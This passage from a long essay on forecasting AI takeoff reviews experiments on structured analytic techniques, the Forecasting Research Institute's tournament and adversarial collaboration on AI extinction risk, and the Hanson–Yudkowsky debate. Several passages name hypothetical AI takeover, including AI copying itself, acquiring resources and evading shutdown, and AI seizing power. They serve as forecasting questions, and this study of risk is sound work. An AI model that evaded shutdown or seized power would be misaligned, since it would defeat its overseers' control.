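| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

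(Some totals in the control group are smaller because not everyone's notes allowed the comparison.)

A random guess would be right one time in four, so neither group did much better than chance. Analysts who had taken the course paid more attention to diagnostic evidence and were far more likely to test their conclusions, but they were no more likely to get the right answer.

One likely reason is that ACH has no step for starting probabilities. Suppose you think an abrupt takeoff has a 10% chance and a gradual one 90%. You then see a result that has a 50% chance of occurring if takeoff will be abrupt and a 10% chance if it will be gradual. An ACH table would have one inconsistency against a gradual takeoff and none against an abrupt one, so the abrupt takeoff would rank higher. But multiplying the probabilities gives 5% for abrupt and 9% for gradual, so a gradual takeoff is still more likely,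 at 9/14, or about 64%.

Most of the trained analysts also ignored the rule that makes ACH distinctive. Only five of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, while nineteen added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own method was better because it doesn't discard relevant information. But because the analysts departed from the rule, the experiment tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which isn't quite ACH as Heuer designed it. Such departures may be normal, since Trent, Voshell and Patterson reported in 2007 that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

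After finishing the problem, the analysts gave a separate probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. A typical answer was 21 percentage points from the correct one in the control group and 26 points in the ACH group. With 25 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error for the whole sample fell from 23 points to 15. When they then averaged the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts, it fell to 9. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, so the adjustment mostly helped by pulling inflated answers back towards an even split. Averaging also improved the order in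 which the group ranked the tribes, which averaging random numbers didn't do. But averaging hides disagreement, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why two analysts disagree.

### Vague evidence, order and double counting

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, in which one answer was rated "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with standard NATO ratings, such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged". Participants first said what probability each of these terms meant to them. The researchers could then calculate what each person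 ought to conclude from their own interpretation of the evidence.

The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence. They built the six cases as three mirrored pairs, in which the evidence for a gang member in one case was the evidence for a street artist in the other. A perfectly coherent person would swap the two probabilities from one case to the other. ACH users deviated from this by an average of 22 points and the control group by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance.

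Both groups gave the two alternatives probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and both were much too cautious. By their own reading of the evidence, their answers should have been 33 points away from 50–50 on average, but they were only 13 points away. ACH didn't help with either problem. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right shouldn't favour either hypothesis, but ACH users treated such a claim as support for what the informant said, with roughly a third of the effect of a claim that was certain to be true.

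These participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from a short on-screen introduction. Each case had only three items of evidence, which most people can keep in mind without a table. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ACH doesn't correct common errors in handling probabilities than that it doesn't help with large, complicated problems.

ACH was originally meant to reduce confirmation bias, and the results there are hardly better. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which the weight people give to evidence depends on when they see it. These effects could matter in arguments about takeoff, where people may have read one vivid scenario years before anything else. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect, taught some of them ACH, and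 gave the rest only some information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the students taught ACH reported using the table.

In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked mock analysts for probabilities before and after they used ACH. Their answers were less coherent afterwards and no more accurate than a control group's. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, even more so when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Anyone who fills a table about takeoff with ten test results from the same few AI models could make this mistake, and would then be far too confident about the date.

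David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and a prominent critic of structured techniques, worked on three of the experiments, those with the tribes, the graffiti cases and the correlated clues. They still count as evidence, but his involvement makes the separate experiments by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues more valuable. Neither of these found that ACH helped.

### The favourable evidence

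The best result for structured hypothesis testing is also one of the oldest. In 2000, Robert Folker of the Joint Military Intelligence College reported two controlled experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. According to Artner and colleagues, the technique markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve core techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". But the experiments on ACH available at the time were very small. In one from the MITRE Corporation, with 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without an intelligence background but not in professionals, who had shown less of it to begin with. Others used nine groups of three students, or 27 junior engineers. Dhami and colleagues point out that in some of these experiments, people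 in the control group already knew ACH and may have used it. I would give more weight to the larger randomised experiments, which came after Coulthart's review.

Artner and colleagues instead ran a pilot study of 63 finished documents from 2013 and 2014, written by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique. These generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes than the rest, which tended to give a single forecast and assume that current trends would continue. One CIA paper, for example, identified four assumptions behind a widely held judgement, assessed the evidence for and against each, and examined what would follow if that assumption was wrong.

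This benefit is relevant to AI forecasts because anyone who extends a trend line takes a position on what kind of change to expect, usually without saying so. A technique that prompts forecasters to consider what would happen if the trend broke separates the question of what kind of change is coming from the question of when, even if it doesn't make their dates more accurate.

The pilot study can't show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts who chose to use them may already have been more open to alternatives, or may have had more time. Artner and colleagues also didn't check which forecasts came true. They judged some papers to be outstanding even though these showed no visible use of the techniques, and found that most papers with alternative scenarios didn't explain how the analysts had arrived at them. Some papers gave indicators that were too general to measure. Artner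 and colleagues present the study as a model for a larger one rather than as conclusive evidence.

In an online experiment, American graduates who could use a set of reasoning aids flexibly reasoned better about test cases than people who worked unaided or followed a technique with a fixed order of steps. If this result holds up, having to follow eight prescribed steps may be more of a problem than having to write down one's reasoning.

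### Replacing one bias with another

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued on theoretical grounds in 2018 that structured techniques in general can replace one bias with its opposite, because biases often come in opposite pairs. Considering more alternatives should help an overconfident analyst, but it could worsen an underconfident analyst's judgement. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that a formula could remove much of the error by making their probabilities more extreme. Any technique that made those analysts more cautious would have made their forecasts less accurate.

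ACH could itself cause the opposite error. It counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, so it may lead analysts to reject a well-supported one over a few weak objections. AI forecasters face a similar danger. Todd found that most experts had underestimated recent progress, which suggests that practising only how to resist exciting claims would have made a group's forecasts worse.

The other part of the criticism concerns noise, meaning random variation between judgements that should be the same. Each step in a technique is another place where two people can do things differently, even though the techniques are meant to make judgements more consistent. Suppose Leila, Ben and Joan agree that there are five weak pieces of evidence against a gradual takeoff and three stronger ones against an abrupt takeoff. In the usual version of ACH, they score each piece −1 if inconsistent with a hypothesis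 and −2 if very inconsistent. All three give the weak pieces −1 each, for a total of −5 against a gradual takeoff.

| | Scores for the three stronger pieces | Total against abrupt | Total against gradual | Favoured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | −5 | Gradual |
| Ben | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Joan | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −5 | Abrupt |

They agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions because they disagree about when something deserves a −2. Anyone who saw only the conclusions would think they disagreed about the nature of takeoff. They could discover the misunderstanding by comparing their tables, or avoid most of it by using probabilities instead of scores, as Heuer suggested. But if nobody compares the tables, the technique will have created a disagreement.

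In defence of the techniques, Heuer told the US National Academies in 2009 that accuracy is a poor test because even a sound estimate of probability can look wrong after the event. He said it would be better to assess the quality of the analysis. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends the techniques for their transparency, since a commander who can see the reasoning can judge how robust an assessment is.

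This is a good argument for writing reasoning down, but it holds only if the written reasoning is what led to the conclusion. In the experiment with the tribes, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. A commander who read one of those tables would have learned little about why the analyst believed the conclusion, and might have trusted it too much.

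Another reply is that the experiments were too artificial. Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, with missing, ambiguous or deceptive evidence, and that they see no reason why ACH should help there if it fails on a simple problem. This is only partly convincing, because the analysts were given all four hypotheses, so ACH had no chance to help them think of one they had missed. Artner and colleagues add that most experiments tested people working alone, although the techniques are meant to improve group discussion. A group that hasn't considered a late, abrupt takeoff might benefit from seeing that corner of a grid empty, but experiments that supply the hypotheses can't test this.

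Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that bringing structured techniques closer to forecasting methods, whose results are easier to score, would improve analysts' judgements about the future. They propose this but don't test it. If analysts attached probabilities to their conclusions, though, agencies could eventually test a technique by comparing the records of analysts who used it with the records of those who didn't.

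### When splitting an estimate helps

Separating the timing of takeoff from its nature splits one judgement into several, which can make estimates better or worse. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that people estimated very large and unfamiliar quantities more accurately if they broke them into factors, estimated each factor and multiplied the results. For other quantities, splitting often made the estimates less accurate.

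The reason is that errors in the parts multiply too. Suppose a direct guess at some quantity is typically wrong by a factor of 10, but you can split it into three factors and estimate each to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by

2^√3 ≈ 3.3

If you split an estimate into three parts and are wrong by a factor of 2 on each, the product is wrong by at most a factor of 8, so splitting has helped. But if you are typically wrong by a factor of 6 on each part, the typical error in the product is about 6^√3, or 22, and you would have done better to guess the whole directly. Splitting improves an estimate only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole.

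Chains of probabilities have the same weakness. Suppose an intelligence explosion requires five steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, so the whole chain has a 59% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will arrive at 33%. Each estimate is only ten percentage points too low, but the final answer is little more than half of what it should be. A sceptic can make any outcome look unlikely by adding steps, particularly if some of them aren't necessary or would tend to happen together.

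When people split an event into alternatives instead of steps, they usually make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In experiments Mandel published in 2005, students judged the chance of a terrorist attack. Those who gave separate probabilities for an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else reached a total 2.4 times as high, on average, as the probability for an attack by anyone. When the analysts in the experiment with the tribes were asked only whether the prisoner was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their probabilities added up to nearly 100%, but their probabilities for the four separate tribes added up to far more.

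Scenarios can have the same effect, since a detailed story makes an outcome easier to imagine. In 2005, Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures rather than to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody should take the probabilities in a set of takeoff scenarios at face value.

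The unpacking effect could easily arise when analysts assign probabilities to the four combinations of soon or late with abrupt or gradual. Someone might give an abrupt takeoff 40% when asked about it directly, but give "soon and abrupt" 30% and "late and abrupt" another 30%. If a colleague with the same beliefs answered only the direct question, the two would appear to disagree by twenty points about the nature of takeoff, when the difference came entirely from the form of the question.

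Conditional questions avoid the inflated totals. You can ask for the probability that AGI will come soon, then for the probability of an abrupt takeoff if it does, and then for the same probability if it doesn't. Subtraction gives the remaining probabilities. If the answers are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the four combinations are:

- Soon and abrupt: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Soon and gradual: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Late and abrupt: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
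- Late and gradual: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

These always add up to 1, whatever the answers, but they can still be inaccurate, and people may still find "if AGI comes late" hard to imagine properly. Two people who answer the same three questions can at least compare their answers without wondering whether the arithmetic caused the difference.

### What the experiments left out

The experiments measured accuracy, coherence and bias, and seldom tested whether a technique could find the source of a disagreement. Heuer thought ACH could help colleagues understand their differences of opinion and make arguments less personal. Dhami and colleagues say there is little evidence for this. In the experiment with nine groups of students, every group used a shared version of ACH, so there was no comparison group. The researchers measured confirmation bias, which was stronger in groups whose members started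 with similar beliefs.

A study of twenty students by Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015) came a little closer. Some students used ordinary ACH, and others used a version in which they also gave the premises behind their conclusions and critical questions about them. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, which should make disagreements easier to find, but the study didn't test whether two people could find one.

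Finished intelligence doesn't always help either. One of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues read presented the arguments of a Team A and a Team B about a country's political future. It didn't say whether the analysts really disagreed or had taken sides for the exercise, or whether more of them supported one view.

A better experiment would start with a disagreement whose cause the researchers already knew. They could tell half the analysts that the Conda make up 30% of the population and the other half that they make up 10%, then pair analysts from the two halves and see whether they could work out why their answers differed. ACH tables alone might not be enough. Mara and Felix, who gave an abrupt takeoff probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, could fill in identical tables because they disagree only about how likely an abrupt takeoff was before they looked at the evidence. Heuer did tell analysts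 to list their assumptions along with the evidence, which would reveal the difference if either of them included that initial probability.

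## Whether structured disagreement finds the source of a dispute

Unlike most experiments on ACH, a project by the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the source of a real dispute about AI. Its participants disagreed about how likely AI is to destroy humanity, which isn't the same as disagreeing about takeoff. But they also gave dates for several milestones, so their answers offer some evidence on whether they expected the same events at different times or different events.

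### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

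The groups were often closer on near-term AI developments, though both could be badly wrong. The experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but it is harder to say what that implies about extinction. The institute writes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it hopes questions resolving in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-run risks.

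Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying about AI, since AI was only one of about a dozen topics. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Both explanations imply that the groups would converge if they talked longer and only about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in their 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the questions that divide them. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had eleven members, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had eleven members, made up of AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy,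 which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group's members.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics read the standard arguments for concern and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

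The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the unexpectedly serious response of governments and the public after GPT-4 came out that spring. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but leaves people alive. That participant had changed their mind about what would happen to humanity, but not necessarily about how likely a takeover was.

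Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. For example, the sceptics said that many separate things must go wrong for everyone to die, and the concerned group listed this as a sceptical argument. But people can repeat an argument without fully understanding it, and several participants still complained of misunderstandings.

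Academics in adversarial collaborations report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these collaborators had run new studies together and learned when each side's intuition held. The AI forecasters could exchange arguments but could not produce evidence about 2100.

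### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers used these answers to calculate each person's forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

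They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects the answer to change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The size of a change from p to q is

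q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, a rise from 20% to 28% scores 0.0080 and a fall to 15.7% scores 0.0027. Weighting each by its probability gives

value of information = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

If Alice learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the same calculation would give 0.217, the highest possible value. The question about AI copying itself gives about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

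The logarithms make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than one from 15% to 16%, even though it is smaller in percentage points. Because of the weighting by probability, an event that would greatly alarm someone can still score low if they think it almost certainly won't happen. The sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1.3%, more than ten times its starting value, if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value for them.

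A separate score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's forecasts should be once they know the answer to a question. For example, Blake, a sceptic, gives catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant, gives it 22.9%. They considered whether the evaluation organisation METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

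| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The score uses a compromise of about 22% between Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely the finding is. The expected gap is then about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the reduction is 5.35%. Blake and Yael were the median pair for this question, which was the best crux the project found. It closed more of the gap than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

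Blake barely moves whatever METR finds. The expected gap shrinks because Yael would be less worried if 2030 came without such a finding, and the compromise treats that as more likely than Yael does. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't have changed at all, because the larger gap after one answer would exactly balance the smaller gap after the other. (The exception is a question whose answer would make their forecasts cross over.)

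By this measure, a question about 2030 can narrow a dispute only if people disagree about 2030. A low score may mean that they expect similar things for the next few years but disagree about what happens later. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this possibility and a simpler one, that nobody thought of the best questions.

### What the cruxes revealed

For six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, the median person in each group said the answer would not change their forecast of catastrophe. Questions about capability milestones made little more difference. The concerned group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if this happened and 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10%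 if it didn't. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. That was a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but judging by these forecasts, it should barely have changed either group's view of the danger.

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in response to the researchers, so the concerned group's question was expected to widen the gap by about 10% for the median pair. Such questions show what would change someone's mind, but they are poor cruxes because they don't identify the evidence that would persuade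 the superforecasters or the researchers.

The groups' other leading questions barely overlapped. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether technology that could kill everyone would exist, and whether AI would seize power when it had the chance. Settling one group's main uncertainty would therefore do little to persuade the other.

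These rankings are fragile. With eleven people in each group, many of the differences between questions could be due to chance. Participants may also misjudge how they would react to future events. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if AI killed increasing numbers of people was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on much the same question. The second figure is lower than their forecast without any such deaths. They also expected most policy changes to have little effect on their forecasts, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of how governments and the public had responded.

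### The same events later, or different events

In their long-run forecasts, the two groups seem at first to disagree mainly about timing. The table gives each group's median forecasts. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. A "bad outcome" means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or makes most people's lives miserable.

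| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
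| No bad outcome in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups give similar chances of a bad outcome, 40% and 30%. The concerned group expects nearly all the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

But the groups seem to have different bad outcomes in mind. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for the various kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%, a little under half of their 35% total for bad outcomes. The sceptics' add up to less than 0.1%, under a hundredth of their total. These shares are rough, because medians for separate outcomes needn't add up to the median for the total. The sceptics worried mainly about misery, especially from people misusing AI, for instance to run a surveillance state.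 The survey didn't break down the later centuries in this way, so the agreement over a thousand years may come partly from grouping very different futures together.

The date of powerful AI can't explain the gap either. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI by 2100, so assuming that it arrives by then leaves the two groups about as far apart as before. A sceptic could still expect it late enough in the century to leave little time for a catastrophe before 2100. To see how late, suppose powerful AI has the same chance of destroying humanity in every year after it arrives. If it arrives in 2040 and the total risk by 2100 is 20%, that chance is about 0.37% a year. At that rate, a sceptic would have to expect powerful AI about four months before 2100 to reach the sceptics' figure of 0.12%.

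The annual risk might stay close to zero for a long time after powerful AI arrives and then rise as AI gains power. Many of the sceptics seem to have believed this, since they expected powerful AI this century but didn't expect AI to displace humans until 2450. They thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments might not deploy powerful AI widely. The concerned group argued that human-level AI would rapidly speed up AI research and could act in the physical world through people and computer systems, without waiting for robots.

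Most of the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450 comes from how long each group thinks AI will take to get from powerful to dominant. The gap is therefore mostly a disagreement about takeoff speed, which is part of the nature of the change, rather than about timing. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", so they expected a different outcome.

A better test would have been to ask the groups for the chance of catastrophe within fifty years of powerful AI, whenever it arrives. If their answers had been similar, their disagreement would have been about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues say they have yet to explain why the sceptics expect a long gap between powerful AI and AI dominance.

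Agreeing on a dramatic milestone might not help much. Ten participants thought economic growth of more than 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Participants in both groups were divided this way, so two people could expect the same boom in the same year and draw opposite conclusions about the risk.

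Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the dispute comes from more basic beliefs than those about AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are beliefs about what kind of change to expect, and people held them before they considered any forecast for 2030. The two groups seem to have differed in their starting assumptions, like Mara and Felix, who could fill in identical tables of evidence and still disagree.

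The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This might reflect a general difference in how the two groups think. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation, which is that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who predict continuity can point to the historical record. If so, people who expect an abrupt takeoff will usually have the longer argument, however they think about other subjects. The institute could check this by asking the same people about a subject on which the sceptics predict a break.

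### Choosing a scenario is not giving a probability

The institute's 2025 expert panel drew the objection that its wording turned choices between scenarios into probabilities. This could hide the source of a disagreement before anyone looks for it.

Suppose people read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimate what share of a panel will eventually pick each one as the best match. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will pick rapid progress should answer 30%, and sees no chance that most of the panel will pick it. Someone who sees a 30% chance that everybody will pick it and a 70% chance that nobody will should also answer 30%, because that is the expected share. Reporting both answers as a 30% chance of rapid progress misrepresents the first person and makes two people with very different expectations appear to agree.

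Asking people to choose the most likely scenario causes a different error, because the share of people who choose a scenario can differ from the probability they give it. If every member of a panel gives rapid progress a 30% chance and moderate progress a 70% chance, nobody will choose rapid progress. If 30% of the members are certain of rapid progress, 30% will choose it, although none of them gives it a 30% chance.

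Scenarios can also combine the timing of a takeoff with its nature. If a scenario of rapid progress describes what AI can do by a fixed year, someone who expects an abrupt takeoff twenty years later has to choose slow progress, as does someone who expects no takeoff at all. The panel's median of 2050 is for agreement that AGI exists, so someone could give that date while expecting the technology to arrive in 2035 and the panel to argue about it until then.

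### Taking public arguments apart

Adversarial collaboration needs willing opponents and weeks of their time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead used language models to find where people's public arguments diverge. They worked from long interviews with researchers, executives and other guests in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

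The models broke what guests said about AI's risks and effects into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the speaker left out a step that the argument needed, and the models filled it in.

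The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met. For each conflicting pair, the models looked for claims that couldn't both be true and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. On existential risk, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs conflicted.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
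|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers talked a lot about present facts, but they disagreed far more about what will happen and what causes what. On existential risk, this fits the adversarial collaboration, in which both sides thought extinction would be terrible but disagreed about whether AI would cause it. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where some guests doubted that a relationship with a machine could count as real.

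The study's distinction between forecasts and causes doesn't match the distinction between disagreements about the timing of takeoff and disagreements about its nature, as the study's own example shows. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks gradual development will keep AI's dangers manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. One root of their disagreement is whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The models labelled this a forecast, but it is about the nature of takeoff and would remain if both men accepted the same date for superintelligence. The other roots are whether many good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to unrecoverable disasters.

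The optimists' main arguments also mix claims about timing with claims about the nature of the change. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about timing. Others argued that AI would have no motive to harm us because people design it, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. That claim would be just as relevant if superintelligence arrived next year. Someone could separate the root disagreements about timing from those about nature by adding a label for whether each would remain if both speakers accepted the same date.

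Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them, which is some evidence that the models reported the arguments accurately. Deciding which disagreement is the root is harder, because it means guessing what would happen if two people who disagree settled a point they may never have discussed. A live exchange between them might remove some of the apparent conflicts and reveal others.

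The percentages also depend on who appears on the podcast and how often they talk about a topic. They are shares of the conflicts between pairs of arguments, so a speaker with several conclusions about extinction contributes many pairs. The 25.7% figure for forecasts therefore doesn't mean that about a quarter of people disagree mainly about forecasts, or that settling the forecasts would remove a quarter of the dispute.

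The podcast study covers far more people than the adversarial collaboration, but its method doesn't allow follow-up questions. To combine the two methods, researchers could use models to find pairs of speakers who seem to disagree about whether progress will be gradual, and an interviewer could then ask each pair to assume the same date for AGI. Any remaining disagreements would be worth turning into forecasting questions, including some about the years after AGI, because questions about 2030 reveal little about disagreements between people who expect the same things until then.

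## The debates of 2008 to 2021 taken apart

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on their shared blog in 2008, and Yudkowsky debated it again with Paul Christiano in 2021. In both debates, the participants discussed at length what kind of change takeoff would be but said very little about when it would come. This is easier to see if a key assumptions check labels each claim as timing, speed, jump, feedback (AI improving AI) or locality (whether takeoff happens inside one project or across many).

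### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson argued from economic history. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another sixtyfold speed-up would bring a doubling every three months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence could cause one. But neither of the earlier revolutions left one inventor in charge of the world, and he saw no reason why the next one should. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander describes Hanson's picture as a chain of inventions by many people, as when gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In this picture, ideas leak, firms copy each other, and even a brilliant project depends on thousands of improvements made elsewhere.

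Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide because the same human brain produced all of it. Farmers and engineers improved their tools but couldn't improve the brain that designed them. If an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky later gave the example of minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would live through the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still took a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, as human engineers did.

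The two also debated live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky defended it and Hanson opposed it. Neither position depended on when the explosion would happen.

| Claim | Made by | Label |
|---|---|---|
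| Machine intelligence will probably arrive within a century | Both | Timing |
| Copies of human brains will probably come before hand-written AI | Hanson | Timing (doubtful) |
| Growth could speed up as much as it did in earlier revolutions | Hanson | Speed |
| Progress comes from many small innovations | Hanson | Jump |
| Ideas spread too easily for one project to pull far ahead | Hanson | Locality |
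| An AI that redesigns itself makes its next improvement easier | Yudkowsky | Feedback |
| A few insights could turn a weak AI into an overwhelming one | Yudkowsky | Jump |
| Going from human-like AI to superintelligence will take hours to years, not decades | Yudkowsky | Speed |
| The first project will control far more than earlier first movers did | Yudkowsky | Locality |

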